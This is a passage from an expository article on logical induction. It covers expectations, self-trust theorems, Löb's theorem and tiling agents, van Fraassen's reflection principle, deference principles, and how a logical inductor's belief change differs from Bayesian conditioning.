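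An obvious way to estimate such a variable X can give a result outside its possible range. The method is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the probability that X is in it, and add up the results. A reasoner who hasn't yet realised that X has only one value might give a probability of 90% both to "X is between 0.8 and 0.9" and to "X is between 0.9 and 1". Her estimate would then be at least 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.53.

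The definition instead uses the fact that the average of a random quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding each value. With precision k, the expectation of X on day n is

[P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/k") + ... + P_n("X > (k−1)/k")] / k.

The expectation is an average of k prices, so it is always between 0 and 1. Suppose k is 10 and the reasoner thinks X is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. She gives probability 1 that X exceeds 0 and 0.1, probability 0.5 that it exceeds each of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.7, and probability 0 that it exceeds 0.8 and 0.9. These prices add up to 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. Dividing by 10 gives an expectation of 0.5, which is the mean of 0.2 and 0.8.

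Garrabrant and his co-authors write E_n(X) for the expectation of X on day n with precision n. They describe the choice of n as the precision as fairly arbitrary. As n grows, E_n(X) converges to the average value of X over all consistent worlds, weighted by the limiting beliefs.

An expectation is also the price of a bundle that contains 1/n of a share in each of n sentences. In every consistent world, the bundle is worth the value of X to within 1/n, so the theorems about combinations of sentences carry over to expectations. For example, expectations are linear in a timely manner. If the theory proves for every n that Z_n = a_n X_n + b_n Y_n, then

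a_n E_n(X_n) + b_n E_n(Y_n) − E_n(Z_n) tends to 0.

The three sequences of variables must be efficiently computable, and the coefficients a_n and b_n must be bounded, though they may depend continuously on the prices. Suppose X_n and Y_n are the outputs of two slow programs on input n, and Z_n is their average. If the reasoner expects 0.4 from one program and 0.8 from the other, she comes to expect an average of about 0.6, even if she can't run either program.

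Probabilities are a special case of expectations. The indicator of a sentence φ is the variable that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so each of the n claims in its bundle is equivalent to φ. For an efficiently computable sequence φ₁, φ₂, ..., the difference between the expectation of φ_n's indicator and P_n(φ_n) therefore tends to 0.

### What the reasoner expects her own belief to be

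The price of φ_n on day n is itself a logically uncertain variable, since a program calculates it. The reasoner's expectation of this price agrees with the price itself in a timely manner:

E_n("P_n(φ_n)") − P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

Likewise, for efficiently computable variables X_n, the difference between E_n("E_n(X_n)") and E_n(X_n) tends to 0. In every consistent world, "P_n(φ_n)" equals the price the market actually gives φ_n on day n. If the reasoner's expectation of it were too low by a fixed margin infinitely often, a trader could see the actual price, buy the bundle and wait for the deductive process to confirm its value.

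Unlike the introspection theorem, these results need no margins around a threshold, because a small error about a price changes the price's expected value only slightly. They also hold for the paradoxical sentences. For large n, the reasoner prices χ_n at about 80 cents and expects its price to be about 80 cents, even though she is uncertain which side of 80 cents that price is on.

Expectations also put the liar and its opposite into a common form. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, built from the operations that traders may use. By the diagonal lemma, there are variables X_n that provably equal f(E_n(X_n)), so each variable's value depends on what the reasoner expects it to be. Because this equality is provable, the gap between E_n(X_n) and f(E_n(X_n)) tends to 0. Her expectations therefore approach the fixed points of f, the values x with f(x) = x.

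| f(x) | Possible expectations in the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 − x | 0.5 |
| x² | 0 or 1 |
| x | Any value from 0 to 1 |

If f(x) is 1 − x, the variable is high when she expects it to be low, and the only stable expectation is 0.5. If f(x) is x, the variable equals whatever she expects, so every expectation is correct and the criterion does not favor any of them.

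## Trust in its own later beliefs

People who put a hard problem aside until next month usually expect to judge it better then. Garrabrant and colleagues call this expectation self-trust. They trace the desire for it back at least to David Hilbert's writing in 1902, when mathematicians were looking for logics that could be used to justify their own methods. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a reasoner who believes only what she can prove from having much self-trust.

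### Why a theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) presumably also accepts that whatever PA proves is true. For a single sentence φ, PA can express this as "if PA proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem, which can be proved using the second incompleteness theorem, shows that PA proves this implication only if it proves φ.

1. Suppose PA proves the implication but doesn't prove φ.
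2. Add "not φ" to PA as an axiom. The new theory is consistent, since a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of φ in PA.
3. The new theory proves that PA does not prove φ, because otherwise the implication would make φ true.
4. The new theory can also carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves its own consistency.
5. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so the supposition was wrong.

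If PA proved the implication for every φ, it would therefore prove every sentence, including "0=1". For the same reason, no consistent theory with computably listable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own version of the implication for every φ.

The difficulty comes from proofs of unlimited length. For any fixed k, PA does prove "if PA proves φ in at most k characters, then φ". There are only finitely many strings of at most k characters, so a finite check settles whether any of them is a proof of φ. If one is, then PA proves φ, and if none is, then PA proves that the "if" part is false.

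A logical inductor learns to rely on proofs in the same piecemeal way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to a dollar, because each such claim is a theorem. The result extends to ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Garrabrant and his co-authors admit that this is unimpressive by itself, since a method that assumed every theory consistent until refuted would do just as well. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, even when their shortest contradictions are far too long to find. If an efficient program lists only inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to a dollar.

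### Agents that build their successors

Löb's theorem becomes a practical problem for a machine that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called them "tiling" agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

Take an agent that acts only after proving in PA that the action serves its goal, and that is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule. If it had to work out every action of the successor in advance, there would be little point in building one. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. They call this the Vingean principle. The agent has to argue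 in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if PA proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

An agent that reasons in PA cannot establish step 2. An agent that reasons in ZFC could, because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers. That agent could then approve a successor that reasons in PA, but each generation would have to use weaker axioms than the one before.

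Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would approve their successors. Logical induction partly fills this gap with theorems about how much a reasoner trusts its own later probabilities.

### No expected net update

In ordinary probability theory, this kind of trust is automatic. Suppose a detective will learn tomorrow whether a fingerprint belongs to Miss Scarlet. His probability today that she is the murderer must equal the average of the two probabilities he might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. If he already knew that tomorrow's evidence would convince him of her guilt, he would be convinced today.

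That argument assumes that beliefs change only by conditioning on evidence. A logical inductor's prices also change because the algorithm has had longer to calculate, so Garrabrant and colleagues need a separate proof. Let f be a deferral function, which sends day n to a later day f(n), such as day 2n or day 10ⁿ. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and write Q_n for the price of φ_n on day f(n). On day n, the reasoner doesn't know Q_n, but she has an expectation of it, as she does of any number that a long computation defines. The theorem called "no expected net update" is that

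P_n(φ_n) − E_n(Q_n) tends to 0.

For example, suppose that by day f(n) the reasoner will have finished a slow test of the claim φ_n. If the test succeeds, she will believe φ_n with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.2. On day n, she gives the test a 25% chance of success. She then expects a later price of

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.375.

If she faces this situation for every n, her price for φ_n on day n must approach 37.5 cents. The price will still change a lot once she has the result. The theorem rules out only changes whose average direction she can predict.

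To see why, suppose the price on day n were 30 cents. A trader could buy a share of φ_n for 30 cents and sell a bundle of shares worth Q_n dollars for 37.5 cents. On day f(n), the reasoner knows her own price well enough that the share and the bundle cost almost the same. The trader then sells the share, buys back the bundle and keeps about 7.5 cents. It never has to learn whether φ_n is true, so the result also holds for independent sentences. The formal proof applies preemptive learning to the difference between φ_n and Q_n. The expectation of this difference is near 0 on day f(n), so it is already near 0 on day n. The trader has to recognise day f(n) when it comes, so a program must be able to compute f in time polynomial in f(n).

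The same holds for estimates of numbers. If X₁, X₂, ... are efficiently computable variables, the reasoner's expectation of X_n on day n agrees with what she then expects her expectation to be on day f(n), up to an error that tends to 0. Once she has learned how her expectations work, she won't report that a quantity seems low today while predicting that she will find out tomorrow that it is high.

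### Trust under conditions

A reasoner could satisfy this theorem and still distrust her later beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe an "anti-expert" whose opinions are reliably wrong. Suppose you give φ a probability of 50%, and you know that the anti-expert gives it 20% if it is true and 80% if it is false. Your expectation of the anti-expert's probability is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches your own. Yet if you learned that the anti-expert gave φ 80%, you would conclude that φ was false.

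Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this attitude with a stronger theorem, in which the reasoner considers only some of the ways her later beliefs might turn out. Let w_n be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends efficiently and continuously on the prices up to day f(n), and let Y_n be the reasoner's expectation of X_n on day f(n). Then

E_n(X_n × w_n) − E_n(Y_n × w_n) tends to 0.

Let X_n be the indicator of φ_n, and let w_n be 1 when the later price is 80 cents and 0 when it is 20. If the reasoner regarded her later self as an anti-expert, her expectation of X_n · w_n would be 0, because φ_n is false whenever the later price is 80 cents. Her expectation of the later price times w_n would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, where 0.5 is the probability she gives to a later price of 80 cents. A logical inductor can't hold such an opinion about every sentence in the sequence, because a trader could exploit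 it by adjusting its positions to match w_n on day f(n), when the weight is known.

This theorem also gives a sense in which the reasoner expects to become more accurate. Take the later price Q_n itself as the weight. The theorem then implies that E_n(I_n × Q_n), where I_n is the indicator of φ_n, is close to E_n(Q_n²). If p is today's price, the reasoner's expectations of the two squared errors are, for large n, approximately

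- p − p² for today's price;
- p − E_n(Q_n²) for the later price.

The difference is E_n(Q_n²) − p², the variance of the later price as she sees it today. A variance is never negative, and it is 0 only if she already knows the later price. In the slow-test example, she expects a squared error of about 0.234 from a price of 37.5 cents and about 0.143 from the price she will have after the test.

### The self-trust theorem

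The best-known result of this group follows when the weight picks out the cases where the later price is above some threshold p_n. Let g_n be 0 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at most p_n, and 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n. In between, g_n rises steadily. The thresholds may be continuous formulas in the prices, and the widths δ_n can be any positive fractions that a program can write down efficiently. The self-trust theorem is that, apart from an error that tends to 0,

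E_n(I_n × g_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(g_n).

If we ignore the gradual threshold and divide by E_n(g_n), the theorem means roughly that a logical inductor's current probability for φ_n, conditional on its later probability being above p, is at least p. For example, an inductor that now considers φ_n unlikely will still assign it at least 95% conditional on later assigning it more than 95%.

The division makes sense only if E_n(g_n) doesn't shrink to 0. Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 1/n to ever becoming confident of φ_n. Both sides of the inequality then tend to 0 whatever she thinks of her later self, so the theorem doesn't limit how much she can distrust it in these increasingly unlikely cases.

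### Why the threshold is gradual

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold, and we wouldn't want that version to be true. For each n, let φ_n be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ_n is false. The theory therefore refutes the conjunction "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 0.5", so the reasoner's price for this conjunction on day n tends to 0.

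The later price of φ_n will be extremely close to 50 cents, as with other paradoxical sentences, so today's price is near 50 cents too. Since φ_n says that its later price will be below 50 cents, she gives about a 50% chance to a later price of at least 50 cents. Sharp trust would require her to give at least half of that, or about 25%, to the conjunction of φ_n and a later price of at least 50 cents. But she can prove that this conjunction is false.

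| What the reasoner supposes about the later price of φ_n | Her belief in φ_n now |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 50 cents | Close to 0 |
| It is extremely close to 50 cents, on one side or the other | About 50% |
| It is below 50 cents | Close to 1 |

Someone who knows whether the later price is above or below 50 cents can do better than the later self, which can't tell at the time, so trusting the later self's exact price would be a mistake here.

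The gradual threshold avoids the mistake because the ramp is too wide to separate the two sides. With a threshold of 0.4, the weight is 1, and the reasoner's belief of about 50% is above the required 40%. With a threshold of 0.5, the later price is so close to the bottom of the ramp that the weight is nearly 0, so the theorem requires almost nothing. A narrower ramp wouldn't separate them either, because traders on day f(n) can use even narrower ones and push the price even closer to 50 cents.

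### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers have discussed trust in one's later beliefs mostly without limits on computing power. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle:

Pr(φ given that my later probability for φ is x) = x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* uses Ulysses to show how the principle can fail. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will entrance him. If he expects that he will be 95% confident while listening that it is safe to steer towards them, that expectation should not make him 95% confident now. Jordan Howard Sobel and David Christensen raised objections of this kind in 1987 and 1991, and van Fraassen returned to them in 1995.

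A version of the principle about one's present beliefs looks safer, since it follows from coherence and perfect knowledge of what one believes. But it counts some seemingly sensible self-doubt as incoherent. If a doctor is confident that her patient has an embolism and then realises she hasn't slept for 36 hours, it seems sensible for her to think her confidence is too high, at least until she has checked the diagnosis.

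Ulysses and the doctor both have reason to think that something has impaired their judgment. The sentence about a later price below 0.5 is a different sort of counterexample, because the later reasoner follows the algorithm exactly but doesn't know her own price precisely.

Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it isn't certain what its own probabilities are. They show that the reflection principle fails for modest experts. When you suppose that the expert has particular probabilities, you treat it as certain that it has them. A modest expert isn't certain of this, so your probabilities under that supposition can't match the expert's.

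### Weaker principles of deference

One popular repair is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning what its own probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues reject this as too weak, because the anti-expert satisfies it. Once the anti-expert learns what its own opinions are, it can work out the truth, so the repaired principle doesn't restrict what you think of the opinions it had before learning this.

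They suggest instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every decision, to let the expert's probabilities settle it rather than your own. They call this principle Value. Under Value, you can defer to a modest expert, one who is uncertain what their own probabilities are. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, and you give each 50%. The expert gives a 90% if a is true and gives b 80% if b is true. In both cases the expert is uncertain which probabilities are theirs but is closer to the truth than you are, so you should let the expert decide.

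Several principles directly state how your beliefs must relate to the expert's. Simple Trust requires that your probability for φ be at least t, given that the expert's is at least t. Neither this principle nor a stronger version that also covers the expert's conditional probabilities is enough to guarantee Value. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible worlds, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet wins $29 in the first world, loses $3 in the second and loses $13 in the third. The expert recommends the bet in every world, but you expect to lose 26 cents on it, even though your beliefs satisfy both versions of the principle for every proposition about these worlds.

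Total Trust closes this gap by applying to estimates of any quantity, such as the winnings from a bet. If you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate must then be at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value, and that both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure.

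We can now compare these principles with a logical inductor's attitude to its own later prices.

| Principle | What it requires | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Given a later belief of exactly x, believe φ to degree x | Violate it for paradoxical sentences |
| Matching estimates | Today's belief equals the expected later belief | Satisfy it in the limit (no expected net update) |
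| Simple Trust | Given a later belief of at least t, believe φ to degree at least t | Satisfy it in the limit with a gradual threshold (self-trust) |
| Total Trust | Given a later estimate of at least t, estimate at least t | Satisfy it in the limit with a gradual threshold, for bounded quantities |

The self-trust theorem most closely resembles Simple Trust, which has the same form except that its threshold is sharp. The last row of the table follows from the theorem on trust under conditions if the weight picks out cases where the later expectation of a variable is above t. But Dorst and colleagues prove their equivalences for coherent probabilities over finitely many worlds, so we can't conclude from these alone that a logical inductor would hand all its decisions to its later self.

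In the example with possibilities a and b, you should let the expert decide, even though your probability for a is 0.5 and you expect the expert's to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Deferring to an expert therefore doesn't require your probability to match the one you expect the expert to have. A logical inductor, however, can't leave such a gap between its current probability and the one it expects to have later.

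### Whose later beliefs the reasoner trusts

The theorems don't address the problem of Ulysses, because the price on day f(n) is a mathematical quantity, the output that the algorithm would produce if it ran undisturbed for that long. A physical computer running the algorithm could overheat or have its code edited, and then display something else. The reasoner can form beliefs about what such a machine will display, but the self-trust theorem doesn't imply that she should believe the display. The theorem also doesn't cover other reasoners, including another logical inductor with different prices.

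Like the other guarantees, these hold only over infinite sequences and in the long run. A logical inductor could therefore expect for a million days that its later beliefs about some topic would be worthless, as long as it eventually stopped expecting this.

### Towards agents that approve their successors

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still object to what its later self will do with them. Demski and colleagues therefore define trust by actions, so that an earlier agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't modify the later agent given the chance. They want to know when an AI system that could remove its safeguards would keep them, and they hope similar theorems could show when humans can justifiably trust AI systems.

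Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses at the start the plan with the highest expected value, where a plan gives an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on how an agent behaves. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it.

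The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. An agent that chooses its response to one observation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it presses red on the other.

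Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of the second kind also has no strict preference for modifying itself if it faces no such coordination problems, each modification changes only one response, and some further assumptions hold. This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent needs to know only that its later choice will follow the same rule, not what that choice will be. But one assumption is very strong. When the agent supposes that it will later choose whichever action is best, it must expect at least as much value as it now assigns to the best specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates the principle.

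The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations, which logical inductors can do without paradox. Demski and colleagues therefore start from logical induction to seek a more realistic theorem, but they face two problems.

- An updateless agent judges its plans by its earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, since the criterion forgives any finite number of mistakes, so commitments based on them would be arbitrary.
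- The agent also needs probabilities for everything it might come to observe. When it learns by thinking, what it "observes" is its whole list of later prices. A sentence that describes such a list is far longer than any sentence the algorithm has priced so far.

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a remedy for the second problem. His "Bayesian logical induction" adds rules for the prices of very long sentences, so that each day's change in prices amounts to ordinary conditioning on an observation. Earlier, Martín Soto and Demski had added conditions to logical induction that let them define an updateless agent, though by their own account not a very good one, and they did not prove a theorem about trust in successors. Demski and colleagues conjecture that Eisenstat's rules would be enough for such a theorem if expectations of sums also add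 up properly and belief in a general claim carries over to its instances, even very long ones.

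## How the properties depend on one another, and how belief change differs from Bayes' rule

The 2016 paper proves dozens of theorems about logical inductors. It uses a few traders to prove some general theorems, and most other properties follow from these when we choose a particular sequence, combination or weighting.

### A map of the theorems

| Trader | What it establishes | What follows without a new trader |
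|---|---|---|
| Keeps a ledger of unfinished investments | Preemptive learning, persistence, recurring unbiasedness | Convergence, calibration |
| Repeats a trade every day once logic has made it safe | Coherence in the limit | With preemptive learning: affine coherence, provability induction, introspection, no expected net update, self-trust |
| Bets a fixed fraction of its wealth | Unbiasedness from feedback | The same result for expectations |
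| Buys underpriced claims that show no pattern | Varied pseudorandom frequencies | Constant pseudorandom frequencies |
| Buys very cheap sentences, as one of a family | Uniform non-dogmatism, Occam bounds, domination of M | Non-dogmatism for single sentences |
| Imitates bets at conditional prices | Closure under conditioning | Every general property, for the conditional prices |

The dependencies among the properties can also be mapped in other ways. Garrabrant and colleagues point to two separate proofs each of convergence, coherence in the limit, provability induction and the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies.

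**Provability induction from affine coherence.** Let the combination A_n be the sentence φ_n alone. If every φ_n is a theorem, A_n has value 1 in every consistent world. The first part of affine coherence then becomes

1 ≤ lim inf P_∞(φ_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(φ_n).

No price exceeds 1, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If the theory refutes every φ_n, the second part gives a limit of 0 in the same way. The limit of 1 also follows from a statistical argument. In a sequence of theorems, the weighted proportion of true sentences is 1 under every weighting, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1, and its prices must tend to that frequency.

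Calibration follows from recurring unbiasedness. If a weighting picks out the sentences priced between 70 and 80 cents, the bias is their average price minus the proportion of them that are true. By recurring unbiasedness, this bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The average price is always between 70 and 80 cents, so at those times the proportion of true sentences is in or very near that range. If the proportion converges, its limit is therefore between 70% and 80%.

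**Self-trust from trust under conditions.** Let I_n be the indicator of φ_n, Q_n the price of φ_n on day f(n), and g_n the gradual test of whether Q_n is above p_n.

1. Trust under conditions, with g_n as the weight, makes E_n(I_n × g_n) − E_n(Q_n × g_n) tend to 0.
2. The ramp starts at p_n, so g_n is 0 whenever Q_n is at most p_n. Hence Q_n × g_n ≥ p_n × g_n in every consistent world.
3. Expectations respect such inequalities in the limit, so E_n(Q_n × g_n) is at least p_n × E_n(g_n), apart from an error that tends to 0.
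4. Steps 1 and 3 together give the self-trust theorem.

Step 2 would fail if the ramp started below p_n, because the test would count some cases where the later price is below the threshold.

### What provability induction implies about halting

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Provability induction still gives a logical inductor accurate beliefs about large classes of programs. Suppose an efficient method lists programs and an input for each.

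- If every program on the list halts, each claim that it halts is a theorem, since a record of the run amounts to a proof. The price of the nth claim on day n tends to a dollar.
- If the theory proves that none of the programs halts, the price tends to 0.
- If none of them halts but the theory can't prove it, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" still tends to 0 for any computable f, because running the program for f(n) steps refutes the claim.

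In the last case, non-dogmatism prevents the reasoner from ever becoming certain that a particular program runs forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say she files the program under "don't hold your breath", along with some slow programs that do halt.

### Whether the properties imply the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues argue informally that prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient method can detect, because otherwise a trader could use that method to exploit them. This argument derives the properties from the criterion, but the properties in the table don't imply the criterion.

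Suppose we lower every price of a logical inductor on day n by a fraction 1/n, starting on day 2. A price of 50 cents on day 100 becomes 49.5 cents. The limiting beliefs don't change, and the new prices differ from the old by at most 1/n, so errors that tended to 0 still do. The reasoner's claims about her own prices now concern the lowered prices, but the derivations from affine coherence still work. The conditional prices don't change either, because the reduction cancels out when we divide one price by another.

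Yet a simple trader exploits the new prices. On day n, it buys one share of "φ or not φ", which is true in every world, for at most 1 − 1/n dollars. It risks nothing and gains at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. This sum reaches about $6.50 by day 1,000 and $13.40 by day one million. For a bet this safe, the criterion therefore requires the errors to add up to a finite amount, not just tend to zero.

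Unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, studies a weaker criterion that more sequences of prices satisfy for a given deductive process. According to one summary written from memory, an algorithm that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the weaker criterion admits no new general-purpose algorithms.

### Every logical inductor as a market

The 2016 algorithm simulates a market, but the criterion constrains only the prices, so a logical inductor could calculate them in some other way. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth asks whether a market could always have produced the same prices. He draws a comparison with decision theory, where it is useful to show that maximising expected utility has attractive properties, but it would be more informative to prove that every method with those properties amounts to maximising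 expected utility.

He claims that for any prices that meet the criterion, some market containing all the polynomial-time traders produces exactly those prices. He first makes the argument for a single trader T.

1. In a market that clears, every share that one participant buys is a share that another sells.
2. Add a participant M whose order is always the opposite of T's. The two orders cancel at the given prices, so the market clears there.
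3. M loses whatever T gains. If T exploited the prices, M would run out of money and could no longer trade.
4. T can't exploit the prices, so its gains have an upper limit. Give M a budget above that limit, and it can balance T's orders forever.

The argument extends to infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite. M then takes the opposite side of their combined order.

However, step 2 doesn't ensure that the market settles on the target prices we started with. If M cancels T's order at every possible price, the market clears at every price. To fix this, M could also buy whenever a price is below its target and sell whenever it is above. Ignoring budget limits, only the target prices would then clear the market, and M's extra orders would be zero at those prices.

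The result describes which prices are possible, but not how a reasoner should calculate them. M can be chosen in many ways, and the choice accounts for much of the difference between logical inductors. A commenter on the post points out that the 2016 algorithm has no such participant. MarketMaker sets prices against one combined trader, with nobody taking the other side.

### Learning a theorem without conditioning on it

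Suppose "prg(9) is 2" joins the list of theorems on day 50. A Bayesian would condition on it by setting her probability for each sentence φ to her day-49 probability for φ given "prg(9) is 2". A logical inductor need not update this way. Its conditional prices form a logical inductor over the enlarged theory, but they can differ from the prices it assigns once the deductive process supplies the theorem.

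In the 2016 algorithm, a new theorem affects prices through the traders' budgets. Prices can also move on a day with no new theorem to condition on, because another trader joins TradingFirm and the existing traders' programs get more time to run.

A Dutch book that runs over time is a standard defence of conditioning. Suppose a reasoner gives ψ a probability of 50% and gives φ a probability of 30% given ψ, but plans to give φ 50% if she learns ψ. A bookie who knows the plan makes two trades with her:

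- He buys a share of φ for 30 cents, on the understanding that they cancel the sale if ψ is false.
- He sells her a fifth of a share of ψ for 10 cents.

If ψ is false, he keeps the 10 cents. If ψ is true, he gains 20 cents by selling φ back to her for 50 cents and pays her 20 cents for her fifth of a share, so he still keeps the 10 cents.

To profit from a reasoner who departs from her conditional probability, a bookie has to know in advance which way she will depart. If she changes her mind because she has thought for longer, she usually can't tell him beforehand, and neither can anyone who hasn't done the same thinking. The theorem on trust under conditions provides a weaker safeguard. A logical inductor can depart from its earlier conditional prices in every case, but efficient traders can't keep predicting that the changes will average more than a fixed margin in one direction.

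### The mathematician and the troll

Conditioning on theorems can also go badly wrong. In *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, a 2018 presentation, Abram Demski explains Eisenstat's result about a Bayesian mathematician who learns from a troll that announces only theorems but chooses their order to mislead her.

Suppose she can compute her probabilities, they obey the laws of probability as far as truth tables can check, and she gives a positive probability to every sentence that truth tables allow. She is then much like Garber's Bayesian, who knows every tautology but can doubt an entailment. Let A be an independent sentence such as "PA is consistent". The troll can lower her belief in A as follows.

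1. There is a theorem B that she gives a probability of at most 50%, given A. Otherwise, asking whether this probability is above 50% would give the answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refuted sentence. As the argument about Solomonoff's predictor and arithmetic showed, no program can do that.
2. The troll searches for such a B. Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B", and the troll announces it.
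3. She conditions on the announcement, which removes the cases where A is true and B is false. She loses at least half of the probability she gave to A and none of the probability she gave to "not A", so her odds on A fall by at least half.
4. She can still calculate her new probabilities, so the troll can repeat the trick.

If each announcement exactly halves the odds, a belief of 50% falls to 33%, 20% and then 11%. The troll can then raise the belief to 89% by announcing six theorems of the form "not A implies C". It can keep driving the belief down and up forever, even if its announcements eventually include every theorem of PA.

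A logical inductor's prices converge regardless of the order in which the deductive process proves theorems. So no algorithm that only conditions a prior like the mathematician's on each new theorem can be a logical inductor for every deductive process.

Eisenstat showed that a Bayesian can nevertheless escape the troll. The mathematician conditions on the sentence itself and ignores that someone selected it, like a game-show contestant who ignores how the host chose which door to open. Eisenstat's reasoner assigns probabilities to what she will hear. She assumes that a random process like the one in Demski's 2012 prior draws each announcement from a fixed distribution and discards any sentence that truth tables show to contradict the earlier ones. Her belief in A is the probability that the process will eventually announce A.

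If each draw has a 1% chance of producing A and a 1% chance of producing "not A", her belief stays between 1% and 99% as long as the announcements have ruled out neither. It also converges if she eventually hears every theorem. The process will almost certainly settle A within a limited number of draws from a limited set of sentences. Once she has heard enough theorems, further ones no longer affect which of these sentences can be true together.

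This reasoner conditions on everything she hears, and her beliefs converge whatever the order of the announcements, even though her model of the troll is false. But neither guarantee ensures that she recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. A commenter in the discussion of Demski's presentation describes logical induction as "untrollable but not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution" and still ranks it as the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

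### Radical probabilism and the Bayesian reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that conditioning is only one of many rational ways to change one's mind. In his view, called radical probabilism, a person can learn something without becoming certain of any sentence. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may come to think it 70% likely to be green and 30% likely to be blue, without being able to state an observation that justifies these figures. If she thinks a green cloth is 90% likely to be silk and a blue one 20% likely, her new probability for silk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Radical probabilists also allow the 90% and the 20% to change, for example when she thinks harder about what she already knows about cloth. Logical induction fits this view well because its prices can change through calculation alone.

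Bayesians can reply that conditioning can represent any such change. When a belief in φ rises from 30% to 60%, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:4, a factor of 3.5. This is equivalent to conditioning on an unnamed message that was 3.5 times as likely if φ is true as if it is false. Because every change except one that starts from probability 0 can be described this way, the description doesn't distinguish sensible changes from foolish ones, and it doesn't guarantee convergence or calibration.

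Another Bayesian reply is that a program can be certain which bits it received, even though the camera that sent them may be unreliable. It can then condition on "the inference program received this message" and leave room for faults in the camera. But its model must then include every way a message can go wrong. Logical uncertainty also makes it harder to separate observations from the program's other beliefs, because the result of an internal calculation can be as informative as a message from outside.

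Guarantees that a Bayesian will learn well generally require the truth to be among her hypotheses. Suppose she is certain that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and considers both equally likely. The coin lands heads once, tails 5 times, heads 25 times and tails 125 times. Each head doubles her odds on the two-thirds hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After each run in turn, her odds on it are 2 to 1 in favour, 16 to 1 against, about 2 million to 1 in favour and 2¹⁰⁴ to 1 against. Her odds swing further with each run even though she follows Bayes' rule throughout.

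She could reserve some probability for the hypothesis that all her other hypotheses are wrong. This works if she can specify how likely the data are under that hypothesis, for example by giving every sequence of flips a fixed small probability. In the coin example, a test for dependence between successive flips would soon reveal the problem. In a richer setting she would need many such tests, and real data would fail some of them for unimportant reasons.

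Critics also object that radical probabilism leaves too little of Bayesianism. They argue that if its only rule is to resist fair bookies, meaning those who know no more than the reasoner, then the rule depends entirely on what the reasoner could have known. Logical induction replaces this vague condition with a limit on computing time. Every bookie with an efficient continuous strategy counts as fair, including one whose profit isn't certain.

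## What the guarantees say about a reasoner with finite time

A trader exploits a market only if its possible winnings grow without bound, so nothing that happens by a particular day can violate the logical induction criterion. This makes it hard to say what the theorems imply about a reasoner who has to stop thinking after a million days.

### Ruining the first million days

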